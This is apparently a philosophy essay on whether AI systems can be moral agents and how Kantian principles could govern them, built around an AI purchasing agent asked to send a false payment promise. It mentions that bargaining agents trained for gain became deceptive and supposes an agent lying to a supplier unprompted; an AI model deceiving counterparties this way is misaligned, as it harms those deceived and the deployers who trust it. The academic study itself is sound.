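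The philosopher Elisa Aaltola draws a stronger conclusion by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. She distinguishes *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from *affective empathy*, the ability to share the feeling. According to the research she relies on, psychopaths have high cognitive and low affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. She infers that moral agency needs affective empathy, which is a conscious state.

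Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves rationally, which has nothing to do with empathy. Both explanations would allow for an agent with only cognitive empathy, but they don't show that such an agent is possible, and Semler concedes that none exists to study.

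Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to build on, but need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler answers that much moral understanding cannot be built up this way. People know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Someone who has only felt ordinary sadness should not presume to know what depression is like, but can still see that it matters.

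These examples count against the idea that people must imagine an experience to grasp its moral importance. But everyone in them is conscious, so they do not show that a being that had never felt anything could find anything important. Semler acknowledges this and calls her claim partly speculative. She falls back on arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who say that feeling is necessary. She has a good case for that, since Véliz mostly asserts the link between feeling and valuing, but it leaves the requirement unproven rather than refuted. As Semler expects, people who think that responsibility consists in being open to certain emotions will also reject her account.

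Language models have undermined Véliz's claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Today a user can give a language model a reason in plain English and get a different decision. The reason may be merely one more input to the model, but the difference between persuading and programming no longer separates people from machines as neatly as it did in 2021.

The two philosophers agree more about existing machines. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones are not. She finds that they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. Better models could change her verdict on competence, but higher test scores would not by themselves show that a model had beliefs or desires.

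### Uncodifiable judgement and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote in 2015 about autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without direct human control. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their first argument like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
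2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

The claim that moral judgement cannot be codified has well-known defenders. John McDowell held that no moral code, however carefully drawn up, could cover every case, and that people who followed one mechanically would sometimes reach verdicts that seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral judgement responds to the details of each case and does not use general principles. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser add that even theories based on principles require judgement. On a Kantian account, for example, someone has to formulate a maxim before testing it. They take no position on what judgement consists of, but they deny that any programmed computer could have it.

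Philosophical Disquisitions replies that they overlook machine learning. Programmers give a learning system a method for finding patterns, and it infers its own moral principles from a large set of examples. The programmers don't have to write down any principles themselves.

This reply shows that the word "codifiable" is ambiguous. McDowell and Dancy deny that people can write morality down as rules that anyone could apply mechanically, but the argument works only if no computation could reproduce moral judgement. A trained language model runs on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of principles, so it could judge well even if McDowell is right about moral codes. Semler makes the related point that a problem with codifiability would concern how engineers program machines and would not show that an unconscious being cannot deliberate.

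The second argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even to a weapon that never chose a wrong target:

1. There is a serious moral objection to sending fighters to kill if they cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot act for reasons, because they have no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to be a reason.
3. There is therefore a serious moral objection to sending autonomous weapons to kill.

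To support the claim about fighters, they imagine a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's race. He kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Most people would still object to sending him, and would have similar doubts about a sociopath who followed every rule without understanding why the rules mattered.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that human soldiers do not always act ideally either, and that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the trade-off with invented figures, in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection.

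The comparison with the racist soldier is also doubtful, because he acts for bad reasons and the machine, on their view, acts for none. A landmine also acts for no reasons, and people object to landmines on other grounds. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that an autonomous landmine, unlike an ordinary one, would choose whom to kill. But if a machine cannot treat anything as a reason, it is unclear that it "chooses" in a sense that makes its lack of reasons a moral fault. The fault may instead lie with the people who deployed it.

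Their denial that machines can act for reasons also needs more support. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves later linked it to robots' lack of consciousness, so the dispute again depends on whether beliefs and desires have to be conscious.

### Decisions that belong to someone

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks that the main obstacle lies in the nature of ethics and not in the workings of computers. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that ethics is personal in a way that science is not:

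1. An ethical decision is always a decision for a particular person, who stays responsible for it and may come to feel remorse.
2. Machines do not have the kind of individual life in which remorse would make sense.
3. What a machine decides is therefore never an ethical decision for that machine, so no machine can be ethical.

He illustrates this with a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam lets the doctors stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another decade in worse health. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

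Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's thinking shallow. Nobody would say this of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments or took a good mechanic's advice about his car. If the mechanic turned out to be wrong, the man could tell himself that he had made a sensible choice. Adam cannot excuse himself this way, and any remorse he feels will be about his own decision.

The weight of moral advice also depends on who gives it. Words that would otherwise be banal can be profound when they come from someone who has faced a similar choice. Sparrow argues that machines have no lives that could give their words this weight, and no faces or bodies that would let people tell real remorse from feigned remorse. He thinks neither "wise" nor "foolish" applies to machines, since nobody could tell which a machine was.

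In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the story so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, and time is running out. He knows his father better than anyone else does, and Hal knows Adam best, so he asks Hal which choice would best fit his own values and his father's. Gogoshin doesn't think Adam deserves criticism in this version, and Adam remains responsible for what he does.

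Gogoshin also argues that people usually do wrong through weakness of will, selfishness or inattention, and less often because they don't know what is right. A machine might be better than a human at following its own advice. Remorse helps people to reform, but a being that can't feel remorse might still notice what matters morally and act on it. The fact that a machine's values come from its developers doesn't settle the question either, since people's values also come partly from outside.

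The story of Hal is a good answer to Sparrow's doubts about advice. It gives weaker support for machine agency, because Hal relies on Adam's values and, as Gogoshin notes, may have none of its own. The requirement of an expressive face and body seems too strong, since people can recognise remorse in a letter from someone they have never met. Sparrow could answer that they recognise it only because they assume that a human being with a life wrote the letter.

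Sparrow's view that ethics is personal fits better with Kant than it first appears. Kant's test of a maxim gives the same result whoever applies it, and Sparrow agrees that ethical questions have right answers and that nobody makes a decision right just by approving of it. For him, the personal part is facing the decision and living with it afterwards. A calculation could therefore correctly show that the false promise to the supplier is wrong without the calculator having faced any ethical decision.

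### Sampling and choosing

Among these critics, only Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases his case on how language models work. He discusses models that use the transformer, the design behind most of them:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute one's actions to oneself.
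3. Transformer-based models have neither.
4. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality, or being about something, is *intrinsic* if it does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to them, and they are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Self-attribution matters because people answer for acts that they can defend as their own or disown. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has such an act to answer for, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure does not.

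Keshet identifies free will with this kind of agency. In his view, an agent acts freely if it acts for reasons and can regard the act as its own, even if the act has a cause.

The title of his paper refers to the way a language model writes. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software selects one, often partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness makes an outcome less predictable without giving it an author. If the purchasing agent sent the false promise in one run out of twenty, the variation alone would not make either outcome its own decision. The software can also pick the most probable token every time, which would remove the variation without making the model any more or less of an agent.

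His account of training is less secure. He writes that models learn to predict the next token in text written by people, and that sampling plays no part in training. He concludes that they learn statistical regularities in language, not meaning or truth.

This describes pretraining, the first stage. Developers usually then train the model by reinforcement learning, which does use sampling. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a person, another model or a program scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Pretraining increases log *p*(*x*), where *x* is text that people wrote and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to it. Reinforcement learning increases the average of a score *r*(*y*), where *y* is an output sampled from the model.

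The correction matters because *r* can measure something other than resemblance to human writing, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The bargaining agents that became more deceptive when training rewarded their gains also learned from the results of their own behaviour. Keshet further claims that text-only models cannot give their words intrinsic meaning because they work in a closed world of symbols. This claim is harder to defend for a model that runs code or places orders and then receives information about what happened.

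Even so, Keshet's conclusion holds. Developers decide what earns a high score, and the algorithm changes the model's probabilities whether or not the model regards any answer as its own. A reward makes an answer more likely but does not turn it into a commitment. So sampling during training is no more a form of choosing than sampling during use. However, the correction removes some of the evidence that models lack intrinsic intentionality, so Keshet has to rely more on his philosophical premises and on his claim that there is no evidence of a first-person point of view in these systems.

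Functionalists offer the best reply to those premises. They hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that a system may match human inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about the causal organisation between input and output, so his answer does not fully address their position. He also allows that intrinsic intentionality could have a physical basis. If so, describing a model as a mapping from inputs to probabilities cannot by itself rule intentionality out, just as describing neurons firing does not rule it out in people.

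Part of the dispute about free will can be tested. Keshet says that a model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A tester could show the model both answers, ask it to resolve the conflict, and check whether it kept to its resolution in new cases. If it did, that would be some evidence that it responds to reasons, but would not show that it took the resolution to be its own.

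### How far the objections reach

Most of these philosophers deny that machines can apply a principle in the strongest sense, by adopting it as their own reason. They can still accept that a machine can classify acts correctly and that a principle can govern what it does. Sparrow accepts that engineers can design machines whose choices have better consequences and show people more respect. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, and he describes attempts to align models as ways of constraining and guiding them. Both positions are compatible with a purchasing agent that reliably refuses to make false promises.

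If no set of rules can capture moral judgement, a system that relies on rules will sometimes classify acts wrongly. Véliz extends this worry to conduct, arguing that algorithms can pursue only substitutes for morality, such as a rule against making people cry. A robot that followed this rule would refuse to vaccinate children. Its developers could add an exception for vaccines, but she expects the robot to go wrong again in situations they had not foreseen.

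How often this happens depends on the system, and testers can measure it by giving the system unfamiliar cases, without knowing whether it is conscious. If the purchasing agent refused to make any false promise, however the manager worded the request, Véliz could accept this and still deny that the agent valued honesty. She would also still hold its designers and users responsible for what it did, because one of her main reasons for denying that algorithms are moral agents is that people could otherwise blame their tools.

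## Whether principles can govern a system treated as an impersonal cause

Other philosophers agree with Véliz that a purchasing agent bears no moral responsibility, and they have asked which principles can still govern its conduct. They disagree about much else, including whether to call the system an agent.

### Good and evil without a mind

Philosophers have traditionally distinguished moral evils such as war and torture, which people bring about, from natural evils such as earthquakes and disease. Floridi and Sanders argue in *Artificial Evil* that autonomous software has created hybrid cases. If the purchasing agent deceived the valve supplier without anyone wanting or expecting it to, the supplier's loss would come from something people made, but not from anyone's bad intention.

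Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out when such a system counts as an agent. They think nobody can answer this without first choosing a *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features that an observer takes into account. A car's owner, a mechanic and an insurer would list different facts about the same car, and all three lists could be accurate. At a chosen level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

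- *Interactivity*: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Their example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie made from matchboxes and beads. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace played, and after a draw or a win adds more of them, so losing moves become rarer. A single game shows no learning, but someone who watches a long series sees Menace adapt, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also count the beads sees only a fixed procedure for refilling boxes,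 so at that level Menace is not an agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent saves notes on past orders and reads them before placing a new one. A manager who sees only its emails would notice that it bargains differently with suppliers who have delivered late. An engineer who can inspect the notes and the model would see an unchanged network processing a longer text. By the same criteria, the system is an agent for the manager but not for the engineer.

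Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two figures on a hospital ward, H and W, one human and the other artificial. Both respond to a patient's condition, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. An observer watching through a camera cannot tell which of them is human, and Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

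That conclusion would be too quick if "moral agent" meant a being that acts for moral reasons and is responsible for what it does, because the camera may fail to record the difference. But Floridi and Sanders mean less than this. They call something *accountable* for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and *responsible* only if it also had the right kind of intention. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, since he did not know who the man was. Similarly, a search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving lives but not responsible, since the dog is only playing a game.

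A machine that is accountable but not responsible in these senses is an impersonal cause. Engineers can identify it as the source of some harm and repair it without holding it morally responsible, much as people raise the banks of a river after a flood.

In this account, moral principles take the form of a threshold. Let *x* be the observed features of the system at a given time, *f* a function that turns them into a number, and *τ* a tolerance that people have agreed on. The system is morally good if *f*(*x*) ≤ *τ* at all times, and evil otherwise. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the purchasing agent, it could be the percentage of its promises that the firm does not intend to keep.

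An observer could not measure this second percentage from the agent's emails alone. The promise of €40,000 within thirty days would look the same if the firm meant to pay, so the observer also has to know what the manager told the agent. The tolerance is also hard to set. If *τ* is 1% and one promise in 200 is false, the agent counts as good, although Kant's ban on lying promises allows no exceptions. Setting *τ* to zero restores his rule, but then the agent counts as evil after a single misread instruction. The threshold can make a principle govern the machine, but people have to choose the principle, the tolerance and what to observe.

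The account has also drawn objections. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* compares the user's view of a system with the designer's, and considers whether the table of rules that controls the system can change. If the table is fixed, the designer can see that the system differs from a human being. The paper concludes that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

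Floridi and Sanders could reply that the user's view suits commercial software, since users usually cannot read the code. But a company could then turn its product into an accountable agent by keeping the code secret, and secrecy seems a poor reason to move accountability away from the company. Brey (2014) thinks philosophers can explain the moral importance of artifacts without calling them moral agents. Dropping the term avoids the suggestion that a machine could take over someone's responsibility. Little is lost by doing so, because engineers can still trace the harm to the machine and repair it.

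### Whether a robot may do what a person may not

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves draw a more radical conclusion in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017). According to Sanwoolu's *Kantian Deontology for AI* (2025), they argue that people should not hold AI systems to deontological standards, under which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Their reason is that deontological duties presuppose a moral agent, while judging by consequences does not. On this view, a robot would have no duty to violate if it pushed a large man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley.

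This does not yet show that anyone may build such a robot, since its engineers are moral agents and have duties. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) describes a separate argument about programming, by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, which concerns how the strength of a duty varies with probability. Let *c*(*p*) be the strength of the duty not to expose someone to a chance *p* of death, and let *b*(*p*) be the strength of the reason to provide a large benefit with the same chance. Talbot and his colleagues suggest that, as *p* falls, *b* might shrink in proportion to *p* while *c* shrinks faster. Then *c*(1) could be greater than *b*(1) even though *c*(0.0001) is smaller than *b*(0.0001).

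On this suggestion, it would be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches. But it might be permissible to impose a 0.01% risk of death for a 0.01% chance of curing them. It might also be permissible to program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, if there were only a 0.01% chance that the situation would arise. Talbot and his colleagues apply this to self-driving cars, which they think will very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and doing the most good.

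Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons to avoid harm and reasons to provide benefits differ in this way. They also point out that manufacturers program many cars at once. If a company sells 100,000 cars and each has a 0.01% chance of a certain kind of collision, the probability that none has one is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%. The company should expect about ten such collisions. Similarly, if thousands of firms run the same purchasing software, a deceit that is rare in any one deal becomes almost certain to occur somewhere.

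Francis and Karhu nevertheless agree that people may sometimes program a machine to do what a person may not do, because programming gives the machine a disposition and does not directly produce an act. The disposition can have effects of its own. For example, a police force might announce that its robots will respond to any hostage-taking with lethal force that would also kill the hostages. If the announcement reliably prevented kidnappings, programming the robots this way might be permissible, though an officer would be wrong to order such an attack during a kidnapping.

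Programmers also know less than people at the scene. Francis and Karhu imagine three unconscious patients whose disease will develop into one of three equally likely forms, each of which spares a different patient and kills the other two. A drug would kill the patient who would have survived and save the other two. A doctor who gave the drug knowing which form had developed would be killing an identifiable healthy patient to save two people, which most people think is wrong. But someone who programs a medical robot beforehand to give the drug, without knowing who will die, reduces each patient's chance of death from two thirds to one third.

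One could object that the programmer already knows that giving the drug will look wrong whichever form develops, and so should judge it wrong now. Francis and Karhu answer with the example of aspirin. Lorries delivering aspirin will almost certainly cause a few deaths. Many people think that preventing a death matters more than preventing any number of headaches, yet hardly anyone believes that the deliveries should stop.

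Under these arguments, the engineers still have their duties, though a duty may require something different of them than it requires of a person facing the same situation. The arguments also do not make it easy to give a machine good principles. Jenkins and Purves (2016) hold in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that programming machines to make moral decisions reliably will be seriously difficult whether or not the machines are conscious.

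### Constraining a system that has no duties

Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems have no duties and deserve no praise or blame, but argues that developers can still build them according to Kant's principle. Such a system would be "morally constrained" without being morally accountable. Here "accountable" means answerable for one's conduct, which is closer to what Floridi and Sanders call "responsible". The system would form maxims, test them against the formula of universal law and avoid whatever failed. It might only simulate a person's moral deliberation, but Sanwoolu thinks this is enough to guide its behaviour.

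The proposal reveals a gap in Talbot, Jenkins and Purves's argument. Even if a duty does not bind a machine, people may have good reason to make the machine behave as the duty requires. Speed limits bind drivers, not lorries, but a manufacturer can fit a lorry with a device that keeps it within the limit.

Sanwoolu argues that good conduct does not require moral agency, and gives the example of a child whose parents forbid lying. The child always tells the truth without understanding why lying is wrong. Sanwoolu also mentions a sniffer dog that fails to find illegal drugs and banking software that overpays someone. These failures can matter morally, but people do not blame the dog or the software.

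These examples differ in whether anything applies a principle. The child does more than conform to the rule against lying, because obeying it requires recognising which statements would be lies, including ones the parents never mentioned. The rule governs what the child says, even if the child follows it only out of obedience. However, the child already understands language, has desires and is becoming a moral agent, so the example cannot show that a system without these features could do the same.

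The handler of a dog trained to find cannabis applies the law on drugs with the dog's help, but the dog does not apply the law. If parliament legalised cannabis tomorrow, the dog would go on signalling as before, because it responds to the smell, whatever the drug's legal status. Its behaviour conforms to the law only as long as the law bans the same substances it was trained to find.

Whether an ethical principle governs the software depends on its specification. If its engineers wrote a rule that it must never pay more than the customer is owed, a principle of fair dealing governs its payments, as in Moor's implicit ethical agents. But software can follow an immoral specification just as exactly, so working correctly doesn't show that it acts as morality requires. A payroll program that a company designed to underpay women would be working correctly when it did so. Francis and Karhu discuss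 this use of "correctly" through the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's remark that a toaster ought to toast bread. In the same sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire when an authorised officer orders it to, even at a civilian.

Sanwoolu contrasts these cases with a grocer who no longer thinks about whether to overcharge customers. People still regard his fair prices as moral conduct because he is capable of moral deliberation. Kant's prudent merchant has the same capacity, but his fair prices lack moral worth. The capacities of a moral agent are therefore not enough for moral worth, though they explain why people can ask about the grocer's motive and not about the software's.

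The examples support the claim that people can assess and restrain things that are not moral agents. They do not show that such things can carry out Kant's test, because none of the examples involves an attempt to do so. A better example would be what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent.

### Using one formula without the others

Sanwoolu chooses the formula of universal law because Kant's other formulas refer more directly to rational nature and autonomy. Sanwoolu treats the formulas as equivalent, as Kant and several of his interpreters do, and infers that this one will give the same results as the others without requiring the machine to have a will.

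The inference works if "equivalent" means only that the formulas always give the same verdicts. Two tests can agree on every case and still require different things of whoever uses them. For example, someone can test whether a number is divisible by nine by dividing it, or by adding up its digits and checking whether the sum is divisible by nine. A child can use the second method without knowing why it works. Similarly, a program could use the formula of universal law without grasping what makes it authoritative.

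Kant, however, thought that the formulas express a single law that comes from the will of rational beings. If their equivalence includes this shared basis, choosing one formula does not avoid what the others presuppose. The formula of universal law itself refers to what a person can *will*. A program can use premises about what rational beings can will, and these are enough for a constraint, but they do not give the law authority for the program.

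Even the claim that the verdicts always agree is uncertain. Suppose the manager's maxim is "I will make a false promise to a valve supplier whose name has eleven letters, on the first Tuesday in March, to get the goods." If everyone acted on it, there would be so few false promises that suppliers would go on trusting buyers. The maxim therefore seems to pass the universal law test, though the manager still uses the supplier merely as a means. Kantians usually reply that the date and the eleven letters do not belong in the maxim because they are not part of the manager's real reason. A program applying the test would need some way to remove such details.

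The formula of humanity could help here, and Sanwoolu may not need to avoid it. The formula concerns how people treat other persons, so a program that uses it as a check must recognise the supplier as a person but need not be one itself. The program could apply both formulas and treat any disagreement between them as a sign that someone had stated the maxim badly. The formula of autonomy is different because it describes the will of the being that makes the law.

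People also have trouble stating the maxim. Jonathan Dancy argues that Kant's test does not determine which facts belong in the maxim. Causing pain is normally wrong, but it may be permissible if the pain is a lawful punishment, and it becomes wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. Someone who leaves out the wrongful conviction will test the wrong maxim. Sanwoolu answers that people can use practical judgement to revise a maxim in light of the particular case. For example, someone who has promised Toby $5,000 starts with a maxim of keeping promises. When they recognise that Toby got the promise by threatening them, they form a new maxim about promises made under duress and test that.

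Sanwoolu does not think AI systems have practical judgement but suggests that transformers have a functional equivalent. Transformers use a mechanism called self-attention to weigh the words in a text against one another, which lets them treat "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". This example shows that transformers are sensitive to context, but a model that can work out what a word means may still fail to notice that a threat invalidates a promise. Experiments can test whether a model notices such things, and Sanwoolu's own brief trial with Google's Gemini gave mixed results.

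Sanwoolu proposes training the system by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes an agent's behaviour and infers the goals behind it. The system would learn from examples of how a Kantian agent acts. Since nobody can be certain that a given act came from duty, the system could learn from these examples to conform to duty, but not which motive lay behind them. Conformity is enough for Sanwoolu's purposes, provided the system also conforms when honesty is bad for business.

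### One act with two explanations

In John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim's *dual standpoint* theory, treating the purchasing agent as a cause does not exclude treating it as an agent. The theory defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. Hooker and Kim start from human behaviour, which also has physical causes. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they mention experiments in which a scanner detected changes in people's brains several seconds before they decided to move a finger.

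A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, because it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito weighed its options. A hiccup is not an action either, although the person who hiccups is an agent. But if that person holds their breath to stop the hiccups, there are two good explanations. One describes what happened in the nervous system. The other is that the person found the hiccups annoying, had heard that holding one's breath can stop them, and decided to try it. Hooker and Kim trace this idea of two explanations to Kant, who held that people must take a standpoint outside the order of causes to think of themselves as acting.

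Hooker and Kim then derive ethics from the theory. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and a reason that justifies an act for one person must justify it for anyone in the same position. This rules out lying for convenience, much as Kant's test does. It does not rule out the lie that employees in Amsterdam told the Nazi police about Anne Frank, because they wanted only to avoid giving her family away. They would have achieved this even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had believed none of them. Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous machine, whose behaviour comes from coherent reasons, cannot act unethically.

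The claim that every action is ethical goes too far, because it would make the manager's false promise mere behaviour, like a hiccup. The manager made the promise because the firm needed valves and had no cash. These reasons explain the promise without justifying it, and they make it an action for which people can blame the manager. Kant also imputes wrong acts to those who commit them. One can accept the dual standpoint, on which an action has two explanations, without accepting that every action is ethical.

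It is hard to find a reason that is a machine's own. Hooker and Kim say that the output of a robot's neural network causes what the robot does but is not a reason for it. To be autonomous, the machine would have to produce reasons that people could test, though it would not need feelings or sympathy. A language model can give a reason for refusing, such as "The promise would be false". To find out whether that reason explains the refusal, testers would have to change the facts and see whether the model's explanation and conduct changed together.

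If they did, explaining the agent's behaviour in terms of reasons as well as causes would be useful, but that would not establish that the agent was the author of its deeds. A being takes Kant's standpoint towards itself when it decides what to do, whereas the explanation here comes from the testers, not the agent. The manager can therefore say that the agent refused "because the promise was false" and still treat it as an impersonal cause.

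### Whose maxim the test examines

For the purposes of *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim do not regard machines as full agents. They write that "the human programmer is the agent" and that the rules in the machine must be ones a person can ethically put there. But several people contribute to what the purchasing agent does, since one company developed it and another deployed it to buy valves. The test also cannot begin without a maxim, which could belong to either company's staff or to the system.

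Suppose the agent had sent the false promise. The *system's* maxim could be "I will send whatever my manager asks, in order to complete my task" or "I will promise anything to get the goods", since both fit the email. A tester could distinguish them by ordering the agent to tell a lie that brings in no goods, and by giving it a chance to get goods with a lie that nobody ordered.

Either maxim would fail the universal law test, for the same reason as the manager's own plan. Engineers could use this result to identify which pattern of behaviour to remove. But the tester has only found a sentence that describes what the agent does. Hydrologists can also describe a river's flow with a rule, without supposing that the river has adopted it. If nothing more makes the sentence the agent's own principle, the test has only assessed a rule.

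The *developer's* maxim is about building the system. The developer makes no promise to the valve supplier and may never have heard of it. The developer's staff might act on the maxim "We will train agents to get the lowest price without checking whether they deceive anyone, so that more firms buy them." If all developers did this, suppliers would learn to distrust purchasing agents, and firms would have little reason to buy them, which would defeat the maxim's purpose. A maxim of building agents that refuse to make false promises does not have this problem.

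Developers cannot escape this result by dividing a bad rule into many small ones. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss on time. The driver would do the same when late for any important appointment, and if all drivers did that, the city would stop it, even though little would change if only drivers in exactly this position used the siren. In their later paper, Hooker and Kim describe a designer who writes a separate instruction for using the siren on each route and at each time of day. Each instruction is too specific to affect how other drivers react, but the designer's real reason is always to save time, and the test must be applied to that reason. With a neural network, the designer has to ask what would happen if all ambulances followed its output, which may be hard to find out because the network is difficult to interpret.

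The *deployer's* maxim is the easiest to identify. The manager wanted to get valves by promising a payment that would never come, and this maxim fails even if the agent protects the supplier by refusing to send the email. A deployer can also misuse a system that its developer built responsibly. In Francis and Karhu's example, programmers design a weapon to select targets freely, on the clear understanding that the army will use it only where there are no civilians. If the army then sends it into a town, the fault presumably lies with the army.

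Suppose instead that the manager only writes "Get the valves by Friday", and the agent decides to lie. The manager has no maxim of lying, but does have one about delegation. MacIntosh, defending some uses of autonomous weapons, compares deploying a robot to sending a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case someone delegates a task to an agent they do not directly control, and morality and law already have rules for this. The comparison helps explain why the manager must choose a suitable agent and set limits. But a lawyer who lies in court has a maxim of their own and can share the blame. If the purchasing agent is an impersonal cause, it cannot share the blame in this way, and more of the responsibility stays with the people who built and deployed it.

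The test applies to each person's contribution separately, so more than one of these maxims can be correct. If the agent refuses to send the promise, the manager's maxim fails and the developer's may pass. If it sends the promise on the manager's orders, the manager has done wrong, and perhaps so has a developer who knew the agent would obey such orders. The test does not determine who is legally liable.

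The case is hardest when the manager set sensible limits, the developer tested carefully for deceit and found none, and the agent still lied. Porter (2021), in a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, identifies such unforeseen harms as a problem for the common-sense view that human beings are morally responsible. Perhaps no maxim fails Kant's test here, because nobody intended the lie or was careless about preventing it. But this excuse now covers fewer cases, because published evidence shows that training for gain can make bargaining agents deceptive. A developer who uses such training today and does not check for deceit has chosen to take a known risk.

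Where the excuse does hold, Floridi and Sanders still allow engineers to modify, disconnect or delete the agent without first finding someone to blame. Véliz's worry that people will blame their tools applies here, since a firm might repair the agent each time and never examine its own conduct. But a firm that has discovered the lie cannot plead ignorance again. If it leaves the agent running, the people responsible are acting on a new maxim of their own, something like "I will keep using software that I know deceives suppliers, because it gets good prices".

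## Whether a machine could be a moral agent without being a person

A firm that treats its AI purchasing agent as an impersonal cause cannot share blame with it. Under Kant's ethics, the firm also cannot blame the agent for a false promise while using it as a mere instrument. Kant holds that a will that gives itself the moral law is responsible for its actions, and that the same autonomy gives it dignity and makes it an end in itself. Philosophers who want to separate moral agency from this status either ask less of a moral agent than Kant does or hold that what people owe a being depends on something other than its agency.

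### Sullins's three conditions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He compares robots with guide dogs. People breed and train these dogs for a human purpose, which makes them a kind of technology, yet people praise the dog as well as the trainer. Sullins thinks that some robots already have more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer. In his account, a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions:

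- *Autonomy*: no other agent or user directly controls it. The Mars rovers fail this condition because their operators make the decisions.
- *Intentionality*: its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm.
- *Responsibility*: people can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent, as a robot nurse might have to a patient.

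For Sullins, a robot's intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent, and it needs neither consciousness nor free will to be a moral agent. Selmer Bringsjord, who thinks robots can never be moral agents, uses the example of a robot called PERI that either holds a globe, which represents doing good, or drops it, which represents doing wrong. PERI's program determines which it does, and Bringsjord, like Keshet, denies that randomness would make the result a choice. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's goals too, so Bringsjord's standard might exclude human beings.

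The purchasing agent meets the first condition, since nobody approves its orders. The valve supplier might say that the agent refused to send the false promise because it owed suppliers honesty. But the agent's developers might explain the refusal by training that penalised false statements, and then it would not meet the second and third conditions. Whether it qualifies as a moral agent would therefore depend on who was explaining the refusal, a problem that Sullins's account takes over from Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction.

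Sullins separates moral agency from personhood but not from moral rights. He holds that a robot meeting all three of his conditions would have rights as well as responsibilities. He thinks even a robot meeting only the first two would deserve some consideration, and people would need a good reason to destroy it. He says little to support this, and if the robot's intentions are only apparent, it is unclear what it would lose by being destroyed. Someone could therefore accept his conditions for moral agency but reject the rights.

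### Agents that nobody can wrong

Floridi and Sanders dismissed the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient as "utterly unrealistic", because they thought nothing could affect such an agent. But a firm can affect its AI purchasing agent by retraining it, restricting its access or deleting it. Whether any of these actions wrongs the agent is a separate question.

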